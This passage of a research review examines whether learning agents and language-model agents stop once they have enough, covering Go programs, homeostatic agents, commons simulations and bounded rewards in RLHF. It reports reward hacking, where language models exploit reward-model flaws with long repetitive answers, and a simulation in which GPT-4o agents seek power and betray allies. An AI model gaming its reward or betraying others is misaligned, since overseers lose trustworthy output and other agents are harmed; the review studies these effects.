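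A bound on the reward thus limits what an agent can gain by gaming it, but a learner may game it even when doing so brings no benefit. Metoyer used one learning algorithm and, apart from that one setting, almost always kept the same configuration, so another algorithm or configuration might learn the task despite the reset. Each agent was also alone, so the experiments don't show how a reset would affect rivalry. In a shared field, an agent that reset its hunger instead of eating would leave more food for the others.

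### Go programs that only need to win

In the board game Go, the player who controls more of the board wins, and the margin doesn't matter. AlphaGo and similar programs learned from a reward for winning alone, which is a threshold reward applied to the score difference. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) notes that Go players know AlphaGo for making inferior moves late in the game and often winning by a small margin, and attributes this to the reward. When a program is almost certain to win, a careful move and a wasteful one have nearly the same value.

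Morandin and colleagues measured the effect on a small board against a weak opponent. Leela Zero, an open-source program that learns only from winning, won all 200 of its games. Their own program, SAI, won 194 of 200 with a setting that favours high scores. Two strong amateur players then assessed 20 of each program's wins without knowing which program had played. Leela Zero had won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. The amateurs found no inferior moves by the winner in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's.

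A second experiment is better evidence, because the two programs differ in more than how they treat points. SAI can evaluate positions as if it had to give away part of its lead, so that a won game seems closer than it is. Morandin and colleagues tested the same trained networks with and without this adjustment. Playing White against the weakest opponent, the networks won 97.2% of games by an average of 7.5 points without it. With the strongest adjustment, which treats every position as even, their average winning margin rose to about 31 points and their win rate fell to 80.8%.

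The ordinary version could therefore have won by much more, but it did not play for a larger margin. This is good evidence that a trained program can be indifferent to a surplus, which the game's rules make easy to measure. The programs did not play for the smallest possible win either, since an indifferent program gains nothing by keeping or giving up extra points.

The evidence is weaker on how agents treat others once they have reached their target. A Go program's target is relative because it has to finish ahead of its opponent, and it hinders the opponent as much as it can until the win is safe. Points it wastes after that go to the opponent only because there is no other player to receive them.

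KataGo, another Go program, combines a comparison with a curve that flattens. As *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains, it receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus a smaller amount for the score:

score term = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

where x is the final score difference, b is the width of the board and c is a weight of 0.4 for most of its training. The curve is steepest at x₀ and flattens on both sides. This encourages the program to pick up likely points without gambling on a huge but improbable gain.

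Before each search for a move, KataGo shifts the curve, without changing its shape, by setting x₀ to the score it currently expects. If it expects to win by 30 points on a board of width 19, one more point adds 0.013 to its reward with x₀ at 30, but would add only 0.004 if x₀ had stayed at 0. The flat part of the curve moves ahead as the expected score rises, so KataGo is always rewarded for improving on its current result. KataGo's developer wanted this because it makes the program more useful for analysing human games. A designer who wants an agent to stop should keep the target fixed.

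### Agents that search for a target

Several learning methods use a target to decide when to stop exploring, which is closer to Simon's idea of satisficing. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) adds such a rule to DQN. The agent explores as long as its recent returns fall short of the target, and explores less as they approach it.

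One test was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 for each step until the pole falls, up to 200 steps. The agent learned this faster than DQN with ordinary random exploration. The other test was a navigation task in which the agent has to find the one end point that carries a reward. It also did better when that end point was hard to reach, exploring widely for about 50,000 episodes and then quickly narrowing its search. A comparison method that rewards novelty took about twice as long to reach a similar return and still had not narrowed its search.

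The target changed how the agent searched but did not cap the reward it sought. Once its returns meet the target, the agent favours the action with the highest estimated value, as a maximiser would. The experiments could hardly have revealed a difference between stopping at the target and maximising, because the targets were 195 out of 200 in CartPole and the maximum of 1 in the navigation task. Setting the CartPole target at 100 would test whether the agent stops. An agent with this rule would probably keep balancing the pole past 100, since nothing in the rule would make it let the pole fall.

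Related methods also use the target to guide search. Nakamura, Takahashi and Kono (2025), in *Dual Reinforcement Learning for Satisficing Levels in Target-Oriented Exploration*, adjust the target step by step. Finding the best policy may take more exploration than an agent can ever do, so Arumugam, Gummadi and Kumar (2024), in *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, have their agent learn a good-enough policy that requires less experience. That policy may still collect far more reward than a particular amount.

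Unlike these, Dumas's algorithms are designed to make the average return equal the target. In the simplest training task reported in *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, the agent chose repeatedly among options with noisy rewards. Whatever its target, it first picked the most rewarding options and overshot. Later it began to avoid reward towards the end of each episode, and its average return fell to about the target. Agents with different targets ended up with different returns, so this experiment passes the test of moving the target.

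The results were weaker in gridworlds. Aspiration rescaling was also less reliable in practice than simply subtracting each reward from the agent's remaining target. The proof that aspiration rescaling meets its target assumes accurate estimates of future rewards, but early in training the estimates were too low. An agent that underestimates future rewards collects too much at first. With simple subtraction, it can compensate by avoiding rewards later, if the environment allows it.

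These experiments came from a two-month internship and tested each agent alone. They show that an agent can learn to collect a chosen amount in a simple task if its algorithm is designed to reach that amount, but not that an ordinary reward maximiser would do the same if its reward stopped increasing at that amount.

### Homeostatic agents with and without company

Homeostatic agents provide more evidence of stopping, at least when excess reduces their reward. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 learners that started 30 units away from their set point. Over 1,500 trials, the average internal level moved to the set point, and no learner strayed more than 61 units from it. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), a single agent learned to find two resources and keep its stores close to set points of 1 and 2, where they stayed however long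 training continued.

An agent that regulates its own level well may still do nothing for others. Yoshida and Man (2025) studied this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* with two agents, only one of which could reach food. At each step, that agent could eat or pass food to its partner. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy dropped to low with probability 0.1 per step. An episode ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

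The agent with access to food rarely passed any on, even when its own energy was high. Eating at that point brought no immediate gain, but it prevented a drop in energy that could come at any moment, so it was always the agent's best action. The agent also rarely shared food when it could observe its partner's energy, because its reward did not depend on the partner.

Yoshida and Man then made the agent's drive depend on both of them:

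drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

With this change, the agent passed food often enough to keep both agents alive for long periods. It sent food frequently as a precaution when it could not see its partner's energy, and more selectively when it could.

The constant need to eat does not fully explain the lack of sharing. In another version, energy varied continuously and the agent lost reward for overeating, so it had no use for unlimited food. It also had to carry food down a short corridor to its partner. When agents had to infer their partner's state from an outward signal, those without coupling kept both alive for only about 350 steps on average. A partner that starts at its set point and receives no food lasts about 333 steps, so these agents shared almost nothing. Coupled agents trained to read the signal kept both alive for 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average.

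In Yoshida and Man's experiments, the episode ended for both agents if the partner starved, but this gave the uncoupled agent little reason to help. An agent at its set point can't gain any more homeostatic reward in total, so it has little to lose if the episode ends. An agent with a limited appetite can leave food for others, but a partner that can't reach the food needs another agent with a reason to bring it. In these experiments, that reason came from the coupling, not from the limit on the agent's own reward.

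### The missing comparison

None of these experiments replaces a relative-performance term with a saturating reward in the same multi-agent environment, and no other published experiment appears to either. Several come close. Tampuu and colleagues varied the weight on the opponent's result in Pong, but none of their rewards saturated. Rudd-Jones and colleagues mixed agents with different goals in one climate model, but used neither a relative term nor a saturating reward. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) offers three rewards under identical rules, none of which saturates: an agent's own payoff, its own payoff plus weighted shares of the others', and the group average.

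*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) also compares cooperative and competitive rewards in a single environment. Competition drove the agents further apart and made them achieve less, contrary to an earlier suggestion that it leads to more complex behaviour. But this comparison cannot show what agents do once they have reached a target.

A direct test could build on the harvest example. Replacing a score difference with a capped reward both removes the comparison and adds a cap, so an experiment needs at least four rewards to separate the effects. It should also vary whether there is enough for everyone and whether the saboteur gains any of what the victim loses. The table shows how one act of sabotage changes the saboteur's reward if the other agent refrains. Without sabotage, each agent would have 12 units under plenty and 8 under scarcity. The saboteur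 always gives up 1 unit and the victim loses 3. Either all 3 are destroyed or the saboteur keeps 2 of them.

| Reward | Plenty, units destroyed | Plenty, 2 units taken | Scarcity, units destroyed | Scarcity, 2 units taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own harvest | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Own harvest, capped at 10 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference in harvests | +2 | +4 | +2 | +4 |
| Difference in capped harvests | +1 | +1 | +2 | +4 |

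As before, a cap on the agent's own harvest removes a motive for sabotage only when resources are plentiful and the saboteur can keep part of what it takes. In that case, an agent gains from sabotage under each of the other three rewards. Capping both harvests before comparing them weakens the motive when resources are plentiful but does not remove it.

Training would matter most in the two cells with a zero, where the reward leaves the agent indifferent. Agents trained from scratch might never learn to sabotage, while agents first trained under scarcity might keep doing it. An experiment should include both kinds of agent, and a version in which each act of sabotage carries a small penalty. The agents also need to observe their running totals. Rewards should be similar in size across versions, since their size can affect how quickly agents learn.

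The experiment would need many separate training runs, and it should record sabotage before and after an agent reaches 10 units. If capped agents never sabotage anyone, they may not have learned how. Their behavior counts as restraint only if the same kind of agent learned to sabotage others when doing so raised its reward by widening the score difference.

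## Whether language-model agents stop at the target

Researchers usually give a language-model agent its target in a prompt instead of training it on a saturating reward. The model's weights stay fixed during the test, and each reward is only a number in the text the model receives after an action. The test therefore shows whether the model acts on a described target over many steps, but it reveals little about what training on a saturating reward would have taught it. A model can also overshoot just because it handles a long record of numbers badly.

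### One need and two needs

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Each model played ten episodes of 100 steps on each of four text tasks. At every step, the model received the current state and the history of the episode, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

| Task | What the model should do | What usually happened |
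|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest steadily from a stock that grows back more slowly when little is left | GPT-4o-mini took too little, Claude too much |
| One need | Keep one internal level near its target | Both models succeeded |
| Two needs | Keep two independent levels near their targets | One level rose far above its target |
| Two goods with diminishing returns | Divide up to 10 units per step between two goods | One good received nearly everything |

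In the tasks with needs, each level changes by a simple rule:

new level = old level + amount consumed + random change.

When a level is too high, the model can only consume nothing and wait for random changes to bring it down. The rewards have one part for the state of each level and another for the action. A deviation from the target carries no penalty within a certain band and lowers the reward outside it. Consumption itself earns a reward inside the band, so the model has an incentive to keep consuming at the target, as in Pihlakas's gridworlds, and a level slightly above the target is not a sign of failure.

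The failures with two needs went far beyond that. In one episode, GPT-4o-mini kept both levels within about 10 units of their targets of 100 for about 40 steps. It then consumed the second resource at almost every step, and that level ended 227 units above its target. In another, it overshot, consumed almost none of that resource for several steps while the level fell from 48 to 31 units above the target, and then began taking 5 units at a time. In the most extreme episode, one level ended 10,978 units above its target while the other was only 3 units off.

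Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report how often each failure occurred. They marked failures in the logs by hand and published annotated sheets only for the episodes that contained a failure. Their examples for GPT-4o-mini with two needs include a ninth sheet, which suggests that at least nine of its ten episodes went wrong in some way. But the annotations also cover mild cases, such as an episode in which Claude used only the amounts 0 and 7 and a level stayed about 15 units too high for a while.

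### Greed or repetition

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser. Their hypotheses include models falling back on maximising when uncertain, and models increasingly continuing the pattern of their recent actions instead of following their instructions.

The published logs fit the second hypothesis well. In the most extreme episode, GPT-4o-mini raised its consumption from 15 units to 20, 25, 30 and 35 and, with a few interruptions, reached 325 by the end. A maximiser would have no reason to do this, because the task penalised such a surplus. The task with two goods produced similar sequences. Claude divided its 10 units 5–5, then 6–4, 7–3, 8–2 and 9–1, and soon reached 10–0, where it stayed. It finished with 1,076 units of one good and 154 of the other, although an even split would have given it 615 of each. GPT-4o-mini also shifted one unit per step, even when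 the prompt included a hint that balance was beneficial. In the sustainability task, it repeated the amounts 2, 3 and 4 while the stock stood at its maximum, although a greedy agent would have taken more.

Repetition does not explain everything, because both models also had a history of their own actions in the task with one need, where they mostly succeeded. In that task, they were also able to consume nothing and wait when a level was too high. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may have trouble tracking several objectives at once, perhaps because training often adds rewards together in fixed proportions. If a model treats two goods as interchangeable, it loses nothing by taking only one of them.

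An experiment could separate these explanations by removing the record of the model's past actions. The current state is enough to choose well in these tasks, so a model that only continues patterns should improve without that record, while a model that tends to maximise should still overshoot. The explanation affects which remedy a designer should choose, but in either case a target in the prompt did not reliably limit consumption.

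Far more capable models have since replaced both of these, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. In some later tests, though, models still had trouble recognising a good enough result. In *SimulCost* (2026), models choose settings for physics simulations, and every attempt adds to the cost. Domain experts who studied the models' reasoning found cases where a model reached an acceptable result early but kept looking for the best one, despite explicit instructions about the cost. Some models chose a resolution far finer than the task required. Others stopped too soon, accepting a result without checking other signs that something was wrong. Because the models erred in both directions, the results suggest poor judgement of what is enough rather more than a general drive to exceed it.

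### Shared fisheries and pastures

GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, is the best-known test of how language models share a resource. Piatti and colleagues introduced it in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version in which agents share a pool of up to 100 units of fish, pasture or clean water for at most 12 rounds. Each agent privately chooses how much to take. What remains doubles, up to 100 units, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5.

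Five agents can each take 10 units every round, because the remaining 50 double back to 100. If each takes just 2 units more, the pool recovers only to 80 after the first round and to 40 after the second, and the third harvest empties it.

According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original experiments sustained the resource, and most failures occurred because the models could not reason about the long-term effects of harvesting. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger closed models survived more often. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. Foresight alone may not be enough, since an agent that expects the others to deplete the resource has a reason to take its share first.

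GovSim does not test whether agents stop once they have enough. The agents in *Theory of Scene* have instructions to maximise their long-run harvest, so one that takes 10 units and leaves the rest is behaving as a patient maximiser would. The standard measures also include the group's total gain, as *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains. If agents needed only 8 units per round and stopped there, their group would score lower on total gain than one whose agents took 10 each. A researcher could test for stopping with a small change to GovSim, by telling each agent that 8 units are enough and that more has no value, and then recording whether it takes 8 or 10.

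*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a variant of the fishery in which agents need fish to survive. Five agents choose their catches, discuss possible rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can penalise large catches, move fish between agents or remove an agent from the group. The fishery can support all five agents with nothing to spare in one setting, but in another, harvesting alone cannot support them all.

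The language-model agents readily drafted laws that would save the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. They voiced ethical concerns throughout, and the experimenters could steer their willingness to make such sacrifices. By contrast, when Baker's trained agents played a game with enough food for only two of three, two often shut out the third. The comparison is loose because Baker's agents could attack directly, while the language-model agents needed a vote. Refusing to remove anyone is also different from restraint, since the whole group may starve as a result.

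### When a surplus counts as power-seeking

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) studies larger communities in which agents can accumulate wealth without limit. Twenty-five agents, all based on GPT-4o, work in three factories. Each starts with 7 to 9 units of cash and needs about 1 unit per day to survive. Besides working, they can explore, give cash away, pay to create new residents, propose factory mergers or attack one another. A successful attack removes the victim and transfers all its cash to the attacker, while a failed one has no effect.

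Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the agents' behaviour in the logs. Their definition of power-seeking includes actions aimed mainly at gaining "surplus resources beyond what is required for short-term survival", so an agent that keeps accumulating after meeting its immediate needs may count as power-seeking.

In this environment, however, a surplus is also protection. The chance that an attack succeeds is

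1/(1 + exp(−(attacker's cash − victim's cash))).

An agent has a 50% chance of defeating an equally rich victim and an 88% chance of defeating one with 2 units less cash. Each agent is told in its prompt that more cash helps it defeat others. No amount of cash makes an agent safe, because its safety depends on how much the others have. Cash thus works much like a relative-performance term, even though each agent's need for food is fixed.

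The factories also produce too little for everyone at the start. Each factory's output depends on how many people work there. If the 25 residents spread evenly over the three factories, the formula gives a total of about 16.7 units per day, but the residents need about 25. Even with better coordination, the total stays below 25. It therefore makes sense to save for later days, as it does for a homeostatic agent whose need returns.

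The label also depends on an agent's stated purpose. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent attacked another "to secure more cash for survival", which counts as self-preservation. The same attack would have counted as power-seeking if the agent had written that it wanted to grow stronger. A manual check of 30 sections of the logs found no labelling errors, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the labels describe patterns of interaction and do not establish what an agent intended.

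The experiment provides better evidence on how instructions change behaviour. Zhang and colleagues added short descriptions of values to the prompts and told the agents to stay in character. The description of power, a desire for control over people and resources, increased power-seeking and betrayal the most. Cooperation made up about 90% of the events that GPT-5 labelled as either cooperation or betrayal when no agent had this description, and about 70% when every agent had it. One agent with the description invited another to join an attack on a third, then attacked the agent it had invited. Agents with a description of benevolence often gave cash away. What these agents did with a surplus therefore depended heavily on the prompt, and the experiment does not show whether they would have kept accumulating if a fixed amount had made them safe.

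### Bounded rewards in training

Developers do use saturating rewards to train language models, but for other purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's choices between answers, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. The reward model only approximates what people prefer. A language model trained toward ever higher scores may exploit the reward model's flaws, which researchers call reward hacking, for instance by writing repetitive or needlessly long answers.

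Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replaced the raw score with a bounded reward:

reward = 1/(1 + exp(−(score − reference score)))

The reference score is the score of an answer from the model as it was before this stage of training. The new model cannot lower that score, so the comparison gives it no incentive for sabotage. The reward increases by 0.23 when the new model's score rises from 0 to 1 point above the reference, but by only 0.004 when it rises from 5 to 6 points above.

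Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with several rewards, then had another language model compare Gemma's new answers with its answers from before this training. A win rate of 50% would mean no change. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to a range around its running average | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
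| Bounded reward, compared with a reference answer | 70.8% |

With the raw score, the answers became more than twice as long and almost never won. A fixed hard cap, min(score, 5), also reduced reward hacking. The clipped reward's ceiling instead rose with the model's own average, as the flat part of KataGo's curve does. This may help explain why clipping failed, though the rescaled reward also used a moving maximum and worked well.

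The bounded reward had a smaller effect under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the reward's benefit to its effect on the critic, a second network that predicts future rewards and becomes unstable when rewards are large. GRPO has no critic. The way it compares answers may be another reason. If two answers to the same prompt score 5 and 6 points above the reference, their bounded rewards are 0.993 and 0.998, but GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the spread, which turns them into −1 and +1. Answers 0 and 1 point above the reference end up with the same two values. Dividing by the spread can therefore undo the flattening of a smooth curve, but not a hard cap, because answers above the cap have equal rewards. If every answer in a group is above the cap, the model learns nothing from that group, so any habit it has formed remains.

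A cap also has a drawback when the designer still cares about improvements above it. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that capping reduced reward hacking but made excellent answers count the same as acceptable ones, and sometimes led to worse results than no cap. A designer may want a harvesting agent to be indifferent to gains above the cap, but usually wants a language model to prefer excellent answers to acceptable ones.

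### Shifting effort between objectives

Training can also use saturation to decide which objective deserves more attention. A model that solves mathematics problems may receive one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. Short answers are easier to learn, so that reward may approach its maximum while many answers are still wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, therefore reduce the weight of each objective as its average reward approaches the ceiling:

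new weight = original weight × (1 − s)ᵖ

Here, s is the average reward as a fraction of the possible range, and p sets the strength of the adjustment. With p = 1 and equal original weights, an objective at 90% of its range gets a weight of 0.1 and one at 40% gets 0.6, so the second has six times as much influence on the next update.

Wang and colleagues compared this with GDPO, a method that also standardises each reward separately but keeps the weights fixed. Their method gave more correct answers in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks. In a test with a model trained to reason, average accuracy rose from 22.8% to 26.6%, while the average answer grew from 333 to 459 tokens (word pieces). These results come from one training run per configuration. In a separate comparison with repeated runs, the new method averaged 49.9%, against 42.6% for GDPO. On programming tasks, it passed more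 tests on three of four benchmarks but often produced slightly more programs that crashed.

The method thus achieved its gains partly by giving up some performance on the objective that was already near its ceiling. Wang and colleagues note that the method does not guarantee that such an objective stays at its level. If its average falls, its weight rises again.

This differs from a saturating reward because the weight depends on the average over a whole batch of answers, so a single answer does not stop earning reward when it reaches a target. With only one objective, the method has essentially no effect, because the final standardisation cancels the change in weight. A designer therefore could not use it to make an agent with a single reward stop at 10 units. The method is still relevant to Pihlakas and Kuriakose's suggestion that training with diminishing returns would teach models to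 balance their objectives. Wang and colleagues showed that training can shift effort towards a neglected objective, but they did not test whether their models then keep two needs in balance over many steps.

Bounded rewards and reweighting limit or redirect training pressure. After training, the model no longer receives these rewards, and neither experiment checked whether it then stops acting once it has enough. *The Halt Vector* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because it measured how long a model reasons after training meant to make it stop sooner. Each problem had its own token budget, which started at the median length of the model's correct answers and shrank during training. A long correct answer still received at least as much reward as a wrong one.

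The finished model reasoned for as long as a control model, even though shorter answers received higher relative rewards during training and the budgets shrank by 30% to 60%. A simpler penalty on length did slightly better, but it shortened only the longest answers, and the median answer rose from 4,100 tokens before training to 4,414 after it. *The Halt Vector* attributes this to the feedback, a single number for some 5,000 tokens of reasoning, which gives the model little information about where it should have stopped.
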